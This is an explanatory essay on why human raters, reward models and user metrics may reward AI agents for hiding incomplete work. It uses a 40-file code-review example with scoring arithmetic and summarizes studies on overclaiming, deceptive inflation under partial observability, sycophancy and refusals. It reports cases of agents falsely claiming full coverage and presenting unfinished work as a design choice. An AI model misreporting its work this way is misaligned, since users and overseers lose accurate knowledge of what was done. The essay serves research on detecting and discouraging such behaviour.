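# Why raters and users may penalize AI agents for admitting incomplete work

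## What a candid report of partial completion is, and who scores it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through many actions, such as opening files, running code or using websites. When it stops, it writes a final report telling the user what it did. The software also keeps a transcript, the full record of the agent's actions and their results, but users often don't read it. Yang, He and colleagues observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) that developers who delegate work to coding agents rarely follow each action, so the final report becomes their main account of what has changed.

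In a partial completion, an agent does some of the requested work but skips, fails at or doesn't check the rest. It can disclose this or write as if it had finished the whole job. The difference matters to the user and for training, because companies improve agents using scores that people and programs give to their outputs. If reports that sound finished earn higher scores, training may teach agents to hide what they skipped.

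### Forty files, thirty-one opened

Suppose a user asks an agent to review the 40 source files of a payments service before a release and list any security flaws. The agent opens 31 files, finds two flaws in the code that issues refunds, and stops. It never opens the nine files that export customer data. The agent could report this same work in different ways.

A candid report states accurately what the agent did and what it did not do:

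> I reviewed 31 of the 40 files and found two flaws, both in the refund code. I did not open the nine files in the exports folder, so they still need a review before the release.

The user now knows where the review ends. They can send the agent back, read the nine files themselves, or release anyway and accept the risk.

An omission makes no false statement of completion but leaves the missing work out:

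> I reviewed the payments service, including login, refunds and card storage. I found two flaws, both in the refund code.

If a report doesn't say how many files the agent opened, someone who asked for a review of 40 will probably assume it reviewed all 40. A suspicious reader could still discover that it opened fewer by asking for the number.

An overclaim asserts work that the transcript shows the agent did not do:

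> I reviewed all 40 files and found two flaws, both in the refund code. The remaining files are clean.

Now the user holds a false belief about nine files and has lost the reason to check them.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, sort real reports into the same three groups and call the candid one "admission". They gave agents collections of files to review and compared each report with the files whose contents had reached the agent. One task was a release check on 221 files. In one run, Claude Opus 5 saw content from 175 of them and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". In another run, the same model saw content from 167 and wrote that it had read about 100 in full and only searched the rest for particular problems. GPT-5.6-terra saw content from 136 and reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all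 221 modules", which was true, but a hurried reader would take it for a full review.

These definitions do not depend on the agent's intent or on whether its findings are correct. Omission and overclaim can still be hard to tell apart. Smyth and colleagues had a language model label each of 774 incomplete reviews eight times. The labels differed for 69 reviews, and in 43 of those the difference was whether the agent had claimed full coverage or merely failed to disclose the gap.

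A test of candor has to check whether the user can tell from the report that requested work is missing, because a report can mention a gap without making that clear. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous functions, which let a program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote the new functions but left the program running on the old ones. Its report called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility, so a reader would see a design decision rather than a job left mostly undone. Greenblatt also describes limitations sections that touch on missing work without making clear that the agent skipped it. His account is one heavy user's experience, mostly with two models on hard tasks.

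Candor also doesn't make the work good. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in their files, and agents that admitted incomplete coverage missed 76.8% of them, against 58.2% for agents that overclaimed. Part of that difference is probably due to the task mix, since admissions were more common in a review of mathematical proofs, where the defects were harder to spot. Even so, a candid report may deserve a low score because the work is thin. To find out whether candor itself lowers scores, a researcher needs a matched pair of outputs with identical work and different reports, like any two of the three above.

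### Refusals, hedges and apologies

People often confuse a candid report with other modest-sounding text, such as a refusal, in which the agent declines the task ("I can't review code that handles card numbers"). After that refusal the user has no reviewed files, instead of the 31 that come with the candid report. Smyth and colleagues scored Gemini 3.1 Pro on only two of their five tasks because it refused the other three, and a refusal leaves no partial work to describe.

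A hedge expresses doubt about whether an answer is true, as in "The refund code may let a customer claim the same refund twice, but I am not certain." An agent could write that sentence even after opening all 40 files. Reporting that it left nine files unopened requires no estimate, because its transcript shows which files it opened.

An apology can sound humble without identifying the gap, as in "I'm sorry if this review is less thorough than you hoped." The user cannot act on it because they still don't know which files to check. An agent that adds this line to the omission above is still leaving out what it didn't do.

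These distinctions matter because much of the research on how people and automated scorers treat admissions comes from question answering, where the admission is usually a refusal, an "I don't know" or a hedge. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict whether a chatbot user would react to a reply with a heart emoji. The model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, since users tend not to react warmly when a chatbot turns them down. Users might respond differently to an agent that reviewed 31 files and named the nine it had not reviewed. The agent has done most of what the user wanted, which could reduce the penalty, but it has also admitted a specific failure to follow instructions, which a hedge does not do, and that could increase the penalty. Evidence from question answering can suggest the direction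 of any effect on agents, but it is a poor guide to the size.

### Where a report gets its score

The oldest scoring arrangement uses a rater, a person whom a company pays to compare or score model outputs. The rater usually reads a request and two responses, then marks a preference on a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better" (Lambert, 2025, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Training commonly discards the strength of the preference and keeps only the winner. A collection of these records is called preference data.

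If a rater picks the overclaim over the candid report, the record contains the request, the chosen report and the rejected report. It reflects the nine unopened files only if the rater knew about them and let that decide the choice. Lambert stresses that the chosen response need not be correct; it only has to look better to the rater than the alternative shown.

A single comparison has little effect by itself and influences the finished model through a reward model. This is typically a language model with its output layer modified to produce a single score for a request and a response. Training on preference data pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of the rejected ones, until the reward model can score responses that no person has read. It learns whatever features tend to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. If raters regularly choose reports that mention every file,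 the reward model can start to give higher scores for the mention itself. Lambert lists flattery and excess length among the biases that enter this way and can end up in the finished model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the step that changes the agent. The model under training produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle often runs for thousands of batches or more, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Smyth and colleagues point out that developers often assign one score to an agent's entire run. If the 40-file run that ends in the overclaim scores well, the update makes everything in that run more likely, including the decision to stop at 31 files and the sentence that concealed it.

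Human comparisons are expensive, so developers also use AI judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare outputs. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. The judge's choices can serve as preference data for RLHF. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model picks whichever of two responses better fits a written principle. Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one request, and use the score directly as the reward.

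A rubric for the payments review might well include the line "reviews all 40 files". A judge that reads only the final report would have to give that point to the overclaim and deny it to the candid report. A judge that also reads the transcript could deny it to both and mark the overclaim down for the false statement. A grader is whatever assigns the score during training, whether a reward model, an AI judge or a program such as a test suite, and its scores depend heavily on what it can see. Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators that credit stated success may reward the report instead of the work.

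Product users supply the remaining scores, mostly without thinking of it as scoring. Engagement metrics measure their behavior, such as thumbs-up clicks, whether they continue the conversation, the tone of their next message, and whether they return the next day. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tracks whether the agent's edits stay in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company turns user reactions into rewards and can release a retrained version of its model as often as every five hours.

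Other companies use such signals less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on conversational models in a live product, describes predictors of user reactions that were too easy to exploit as a direct reward, so the developers kept them as extra scores for ranking candidate responses. Companies can also use metrics to decide which version to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it responded well, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

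In the 40-file case, timing could favor the overclaim. A pleased user can click thumbs-up at once, while a flaw in the export code may take weeks to surface, too late for anyone to connect it with that click. The user who receives the candid report may write back "then do the other nine", and a crude metric could count that message as a complaint. But Jackson and colleagues argue that real users with work to do are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt to game the reward in effect becomes a bug report. That seems right when the user finds the problem quickly, and Cursor typically gets its feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. Some problems take longer to find. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, paraphrases a forum post by someone who discovered only later that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had.

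### The chain of claims

The suspicion that scoring discourages candor combines four claims. People prefer a report that looks complete to a candid one when the underlying work is the same. Scores from reward models, AI judges and product metrics reflect that preference. Training on those scores passes the preference to the agent. The agent then discloses less when it works for real users.

This chain can fail at any of these points. Raters who see the transcript might prefer the candid report. A reward model trained on ordinary chat might not consistently score either candid or overclaiming reports of file reviews higher. Another grader, such as one that checks the report against the transcript, might outweigh the raters' preferences. Smyth and colleagues suggest that raters may rank a report that discloses partial coverage below one that claims completeness, so that training would penalize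 disclosure, but they did not test whether this causes overclaiming. Greenblatt also suspects the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check, but he infers this from the behavior he sees in use and has not seen the training itself.

Agents might also conceal gaps even if raters and graders never penalized candor. Smyth and colleagues raise the possibility that training tasks were easy enough for agents to finish every time. Every report of full completion would then have been true, so scores could not have rewarded doing the work separately from announcing it. The agent could then keep announcing completion on harder tasks. Several studies have found frequent overclaiming, but showing that a preference against candor caused it would also require directly measuring what raters and graders prefer.

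## Why a rater who cannot see the work may prefer the false report

A rater who values honesty can still rate the false report higher, because they can only score the work they believe the agent did. If the final report is their only evidence, an agent that admits skipping nine files lowers the rater's estimate of its work, while an agent that skips the same files and hides it does not. The rater can't penalize the second agent for lying because they don't know that it lied.

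### The 40 files in numbers

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that connects scores to the outcomes of comparisons. If output A has score s(A) and output B has score s(B), then

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The chance that a rater prefers one report to another is modeled as the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Reports with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A report that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Reward-model training starts from the raters' recorded choices and finds scores that would make those choices likely.

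The following numbers are invented. Suppose a rater's score is 4 times the share of the requested work that they believe the agent completed. After reading the overclaim, the rater believes the agent reviewed all 40 of 40 files and gives it 4.0. After reading the candid report, the rater believes it reviewed 31 of 40, or 77.5%, and gives it 3.1. With that difference of 0.9, the rater prefers the overclaim in about 71% of comparisons. A rater who knew what had happened and cared only about the work would score both at 3.1 and choose at random.

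An agent that really opened all 40 files and said so would also score 4.0. The rater's choices therefore give the agent no reason to open the last nine files, as long as it claims to have opened them. If opening them sometimes fails, an agent that always claims full coverage will outscore one that reports accurately.

### How often raters would have to check

Now suppose the rater checks the report against the transcript with probability q. On catching an overclaim, they lower the share completed to its true value of 0.775 and deduct a further d for the false statement. The overclaim's expected score is then

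> 4 × [(1 − q) × 1 + q × (0.775 − d)] = 4 × [1 − q × (0.225 + d)]

The candid report still scores 4 × 0.775, which is higher when

> q > 0.225 / (0.225 + d)

If d is 0.5, the same loss as leaving 20 files unread, the rater has to check about 31% of the time for the honest report to score as well as the false one. If d is zero, the honest report never scores higher. Even a rater who checks every report, but only corrects the count, gives both reports 3.1, so the agent loses nothing by overclaiming.

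Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, prove a general version of this condition. The expected penalty for verifier-confirmed deception must exceed what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors. In the 40-file case, the gain is 0.225 and the penalty for being caught is 0.225 + d. Their result still holds if the verifier makes some mistakes, provided the mistakes are small compared with its reward for a correct catch and the remaining penalty still exceeds the gain.

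Comparisons can require more checking than average scores do, because a record of which report won does not preserve how badly the other one lost. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied raters who differ in ways that the reward model has no information about. They proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks outputs by their average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count, which can differ from the ranking by average score. Whether a rater happened to check is a difference of this kind. If raters compare only these two reports, the candid one has to win more than half of the comparisons:

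| Deduction d for a caught overclaim | Candor has the higher average score if q exceeds | Candor wins most comparisons if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 0.225 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 36% |
| 1 | 18% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 30% |

Beyond a certain point, a harsher deduction barely helps, because an overclaim that is caught already loses almost every comparison. The last column also assumes that raters choose with the randomness in the Bradley-Terry formula. If they instead always choose the report they score higher, more than half of them have to check, however large the deduction is.

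### When an agent learns to hide errors

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of RLHF under partial observability, where the rater sees only part of what happened. In its model, an agent moves an environment through a sequence of states. Each sequence has a return, the total value the rater would give it with full information. But the rater sees only observations, such as lines in a log, and forms a belief from them, which assigns a probability to each possible sequence. The rater scores each set of observations by the average return under that belief, then chooses between two sets according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

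Standard RLHF treats each of the rater's choices as a judgment of what actually happened, even when the rater is missing information. With enough data, the reward model learns how good each sequence looks to the rater, and training then produces the agent that looks best.

Lang and colleagues divide raters' mistakes into overestimation error, which is how much they overrate an agent's behavior on average, and underestimation error, which is how much they underrate it on average. An agent's apparent value is its true value plus the overestimation error, minus the underestimation error. If training replaces the best agent with a worse one that looks better, raters must be overestimating the new agent more or underestimating it less.

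This leads to two definitions. An agent shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the truly best agent and it also looks better to them. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less than they underestimate the truly best agent but its true value is lower, because it gave up something useful to make its work look good. Neither definition requires intent to deceive. The main theorem covers cases where a given state always produces the same observation. In these cases, if the truly best agent does not look best, and the agent that looks best is not truly best, the latter must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

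In the paper's central example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running computations on a graphics card. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that the log records success or failure, or add a command that suppresses error messages. Installing the drivers alone is worth 1 point, installing both is worth 11, and installing the drivers but failing at CUDA is worth −4. The rater also dislikes hidden errors, so a hidden failure is worth r points less.

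After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers installed successfully. It would look the same if the agent had stopped without trying to install CUDA. If the rater assigns probability p to a hidden failure, the log scores

> (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p × (5 + r)

A failure that appears in the log scores −4. Suppressing errors therefore scores better when p, the rater's suspicion, is below 5 / (5 + r), assuming CUDA is likely enough to install to make trying worthwhile. If r is 1, p has to exceed 83% before the agent does better by leaving errors visible. The rater always disapproves of hidden errors, but this affects the score only to the extent that they suspect one.

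Too much suspicion causes a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best course is to stop after the drivers and earn 1 point. With r still at 1, a rater who assigns 90% probability to a hidden failure scores the quiet log from stopping early at −4.4, while an attempt with errors visible averages −2.5. Training therefore favors an attempt that will probably fail, because it shows that the agent is hiding nothing.

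Lang and colleagues also simulated the example with an artificial rater, and the agent changed its behavior exactly where the formula predicted. That confirms the algebra, but the simulation involved no human raters or language models.

### How well the assumptions fit real rating work

The theory does not directly cover final reports. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater's observations depend on the state of the environment, and they leave out agents that report the results of their own actions to people. They give the example of an agent that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it is not. One could extend the theory by treating the report's text as part of the environment, so that the theorem still applies. But the rater's belief would then depend on how much they trust the agent's statements, which the theory doesn't predict.

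The assumption that raters see only part of the work seems realistic, judging by press accounts of people who rate chatbots. A Guardian report quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes a rater of Google's models whose time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Raters of Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, sometimes had only three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Their guidelines included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a report that Google told contractors not to skip prompts outside their expertise.

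People who rate agents may work under better conditions, but a rater with 15 minutes could hardly follow an agent through 31 source files, even with the transcript open. The raters in these accounts are limited mostly by time and skill, whereas the 2024 theory concerns information the rater never receives. The effect on the score could be similar, since a rater without time to read the transcript still has to guess what it contains.

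Automated evaluators can face the same obstacle. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) considers evaluators that cannot look up the true outcome when they score, because checking it would be expensive, slow or, in a live system, destructive. In the payments review, a grader would have to review the remaining files itself to test the claim that they are clean.

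The theory also assumes that raters calculate an average over everything that might have happened, though Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't do this. Even without the exact calculation, any rater who prefers more completed work and believes both reports will tend to choose the overclaim. The 71% figure, however, depends on the formula and on the invented scores.

Assuming a single rater with fixed values is another simplification. Evaluations commonly use one to five raters per item, and Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* found that this is often too few to capture how raters disagree. Its simulations used data on subjective judgments such as toxicity and hate speech, but small panels could also miss an overclaim. Suppose one rater in five checks the transcript and three raters vote on each pair of reports. The raters who checked will be the majority only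 about 10% of the time, so a majority vote would usually discard what they found.

The theorem describes training with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly. A real reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons across many kinds of task, so it may not reproduce the raters' preference exactly.

### Allowing for what raters believed

If a developer knew what a rater believed when choosing, training could account for the rater's mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating feedback as a judgment of the behavior the rater thought they saw. Their example is an early OpenAI experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows that these evaluators believed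 the hand was holding the ball, the developer can infer from their approval that they value grasping, and training can then reward real grasps.

In the 2024 theory, a rater's belief covers every possible sequence of states, which is far more than a person could keep in mind. Lang and Forré instead describe behavior by its features, such as how many files the agent reviewed. The rater values each feature and estimates how strongly it is present. In the 40-file case, training would treat 4.0 as the score for reviewing 40 files. If the transcript shows that the agent opened 31, training could score the actual work at 3.1.

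Accounting for the rater's beliefs removes the overclaim's advantage, but it may not reveal how much to deduct for the false statement. If raters never suspect that a coverage claim is false, their choices don't show how bad they would consider it, so many different deductions would fit the same data. Lang and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their simulations. Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best behavior in three of four test cases, but in the other the agent still hid its errors. Raters would therefore have to catch or suspect some overclaims before this method could learn the right penalty. The developer would also have to know what the raters believed. Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model to help represent those beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea.

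A developer could also try to change the beliefs themselves. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, proposes that people's preferences depend partly on how capable they think the agent is. In a study with human participants, these beliefs significantly affected preferences, and simple interventions could change the beliefs. The paper also gives a mathematical bound on how much mistaken beliefs can harm the final agent. In its simulations, assuming that the agent acts optimally often led to worse training.

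Dandekar concludes that RLHF can work better when raters' beliefs more closely match what the agent can do. For file reviews, that could mean warning raters that the agent often stops early and reports full coverage. Based on the human study, a warning would plausibly change some choices, though not necessarily enough to reverse a 71% preference.

### When the argument fails

A rater who distrusts unsupported claims can prefer the candid report without checking anything. In the 40-file formula, the chance of checking is then replaced by the rater's estimate of the chance that an agent claiming "I reviewed all 40 files" reviewed only 31. If d is 0.5, the candid report has the higher expected score when that estimate exceeds 31%.

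This kind of distrust also harms agents that finish the job, because their reports make the same claim of full coverage. At 40% suspicion, that claim scores 2.84 whether or not it is true, so an agent that read all 40 files and said so would score lower than one that read 31 and admitted it. The agent that finished could support its claim with a specific observation about every file, but its report would be longer. Lang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in which an agent installing software produces a long log that the rater doesn't want to read, to prove that the installation worked. Some distrust may still be worthwhile. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics* points out that wrongly passing a failed run silently certifies a broken agent, while wrongly failing a good one only leads to a retry.

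Quick checks avoid much of this problem because they let the rater tell true claims from false ones. A rater with a searchable transcript could pick two of the 40 files at random and see whether the agent opened them. If the agent skipped nine, the rater will pick at least one skipped file about 40% of the time. That is enough for the honest report to win most comparisons when d is 0.5. If the agent skipped only one file, two searches will expose it 5% of the time, but the overclaim also gains much less, so this is close to the break-even point.

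Some claims are harder to sample. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that reported adding a tooltip, a short label that appears when the user points at something, in seven places, including a chart button. For that button, it had added only the import, the line that makes the tooltip code available. A rater who tested one place at random would have had a one-in-seven chance of finding the problem, and only if they could run the program or understand the code.

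Checking the result also prevents an agent from gaining credit for work it didn't do. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examines embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated world, using a benchmark that checks both the final state of that world and the agent's report. The researchers took completed runs from 10 models and recalculated the scores as if every final report had been "success". On tasks with a goal to achieve, that report earned credit only when the agent had achieved the goal. An accurate report of failure earned no credit either, so the check removed the reward for overclaiming without rewarding candor, as in the 40-file case with d at zero.

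Repeated experience with the same agent could help too, because a rater can learn how often its claims turn out to be true. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value become equal if the rater reasons perfectly about the environment and knows exactly how the agent behaves. Such a rater could score the agent correctly on average without reading any reports, though the authors call this case unrealistic. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that when a person and an AI assistant work toward a shared goal and the person knows the assistant's strategy, the pair can always do as well as possible without the assistant suppressing information, because the person can ignore whatever they don't need.

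A paid rater will struggle to learn an agent's habits if the outputs are anonymous or come from a model that changes between batches. Someone who uses the same coding agent every day has a better chance, especially if they discover missing work quickly, but they may have to start again whenever the company releases a retrained model.

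## How people rate answers that admit limits

The 40-file example used invented scores. Researchers have collected real ones, mostly for refusals and hedges in question answering, and people usually score these admissions lower. In studies of human advisors, though, people often choose an advisor who gives honest odds over one who sounds certain, and they turn against confident sources who prove to be wrong.

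### False answers and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared true answers, false answers and refusals. In the study, 599 adults in the United States each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, along with an AI system's responses. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a true and a false answer to every question. A refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question." Some participants also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

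Each participant used one of five versions of the system. One version never refused and gave nine true and nine false answers. The others refused two or four times, with or without a reason, and split their remaining answers evenly between true and false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5:

| Version of the system | True answers | False answers | Refusals | Average of all 18 responses |
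|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | none | 3.38 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

(Nahar and colleagues report the averages for the first and third versions. The other three follow from the scores in the same rows.)

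In every version that refused, people were much more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones (about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9). Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and perceived accuracy are separate judgments, and that users may value a definite answer for its own sake.

A simpler explanation also fits these numbers. Participants rated the accuracy of false answers at 3.1, just above the middle of the scale, so many probably thought a false answer had a fair chance of being right. Their satisfaction with those answers was almost the same, at about 3.0. Like the rater who can't see which files an agent opened, they may have given false answers credit for possibly being right, which a refusal can't get.

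When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When the system refused four times, giving a reason added only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Even with a reason, a rare refusal scored more than a point below the typical false answer.

Satisfaction averaged 3.21 over the whole session for the version with two explained refusals, against 3.38 for the version that never refused. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) and came from the refusals, since satisfaction with the other answers hardly changed. At the end of the session, participants also rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it again. These overall ratings did not differ significantly between the five versions, except among participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the version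 that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. A company that trains on scores for single responses could therefore teach its model to stop refusing, even though refusals would not have lowered most users' opinion of the product.

Participants also rated the system's other answers as about equally accurate whether or not it sometimes refused. Half of the answers were false in every version, so the refusals did not make the remaining answers more reliable, and nothing during the session showed participants which answers were wrong. The result shows that people don't assume a system is careful just because it refuses. They might still come to trust a system that refused questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

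Participants afterwards spoke much more favorably about refusals in general than their scores would suggest. They agreed that refusing is more ethical than risking false information (4.12 out of 5) and that they feel reassured when AI systems acknowledge their limits (3.72). Asking raters whether they value candor would be a poor way for a developer to predict how they score it.

Nahar and colleagues mention that real systems may give partial answers, but they did not test them. A partial answer would be the closest match to a review of 31 files out of 40. As a rough guide, suppose a reader scored that review like a session of 40 answers. Nine gaps in 40 is almost the same rate as four refusals in 18, so the last row of the table is the closest comparison. Thirty-one true answers and nine explained refusals would average 3.24, while 31 true answers and nine false ones would average 3.62.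 The penalty for admitting the gaps would be about 0.4 points on the whole report, compared with 1.7 on a single question. Real readers may not average like this. One sentence about nine unopened files might bother them less than nine separate refusals, or it might bother them more because they had asked for all 40.

### Hedges in older preference data

A hedge, unlike a refusal, comes with an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and emphatic expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", in the texts that annotators chose and in those they rejected. The texts came from four preference datasets used to train an open reward model, including comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic.

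Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and annotators chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones.

These differences are small, and the texts differed in more than their hedges. A model may hedge more when its answer is worse, so annotators could have rejected some hedged texts for their content. Counting phrases can't distinguish this from a dislike of hedging.

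The reward model showed a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues had it score answers to questions such as "What is the capital of X?", with each answer worded to express a different level of confidence. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these averages work like Bradley-Terry scores, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers means that the plain one would win more than 99% of comparisons. Annotators' choices were much less lopsided. One possible reason is that the hedge made up much of each short answer in the test, whereas in the preference data it was usually a few words in a longer text. The datasets and the reward model date from 2023 or earlier, so current reward models need to be tested separately.

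Zhou and colleagues would count "I did not open the nine files in the exports folder" as a plain statement, the kind that both the annotators and the reward model favored. Their results suggest that vaguer admissions, such as "I may have missed some files", may be rated lower. They also give little reason to think that emphasis helps an overclaim. If "I reviewed all 40 files, and I'm completely certain of it" is rated above the candid report, the reason is probably the claim to have reviewed all 40 files rather than the stated certainty.

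### Errors that a confident tone hides

A confident tone can still help a false report by making its errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo studied this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), using news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. In their first experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and another group scored the same texts for overall quality.

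Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than factual mistakes or misrepresentations of the user's request. Crowdworkers also agreed most about refusals and least about factual mistakes. Finding a factual mistake takes more work than noticing a refusal. Similarly, a rater can easily see an agent's admission that it skipped nine files, but has to investigate to discover that it falsely claimed to have read them.

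For a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They then checked a sample of the texts themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers':

| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to the authors | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Write authoritatively | 24.6% | 2.2% |
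| No instruction on tone | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Write cautiously | 12.5% | 7.1% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three groups in exactly the wrong order. They found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, which had the most, even though they were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The authors' checks may contain mistakes or biases, and the cautious texts had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

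In the 40-file formula, q is the chance that a rater catches an overclaim, and an authoritative tone may lower it. A rater who would have searched the transcript after reading "I think I covered everything" might not bother after reading "I reviewed all 40 files. The remaining files are clean." This result seems likely to carry over to agents, because a transcript is at least as tedious to check as a how-to guide.

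A candid report doesn't have to sound timid, though. "I reviewed 31 of the 40 files" is as firm as a claim to have reviewed all 40. Texts that seemed more assertive did get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this could partly be because good answers sound surer. The relationship also varied between models, with Command 52B sounding less assertive than Llama 2 13B at the same level of quality.

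Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers who checked for specific errors before giving an overall score let those errors influence the score more. Raters who first had to answer "Did the agent open every file?" might give coverage more weight, though they would still need a way to find out.

### An assistant that disagrees

Sometimes the unwelcome honesty is about the user's opinions rather than the assistant's work. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, an "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, meaning to agree with and flatter the user. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed the model toward wrong answers, the objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers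 correct, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

In the first of two user studies, 200 people each used one of these versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. The objective version got the lowest ratings, averaging 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline. People also trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 against 4.26). The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users much of the time. Conversation length and participants' likelihood of changing their opinion were about the same for all versions.

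In the second study, another 198 people drafted two emails, one about the wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbors, then revised them with feedback from one version of the assistant. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used the mildly sycophantic version. An AI grader scored the emails without being told which version each person had used. Average scores improved with all four versions, and final quality did not differ significantly between them.

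Naveed and Fain point out that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they can't say whether people would prefer a less accurate answer within one conversation. They also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of the assistant's tone. A larger problem in applying the studies to agents' reports is that the objective assistant found fault with the user's reasoning, while a candid report finds fault with the agent's own work. Someone who dislikes being contradicted might not mind hearing an agent admit a gap. The studies do add to the evidence that people's stated values don't predict their ratings, since Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI.

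### Advisors who give the odds

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated how confident an advisor sounds from how certain the advice is. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, usually a basketball or baseball game later that day, and rated the advice or chose between advisors.

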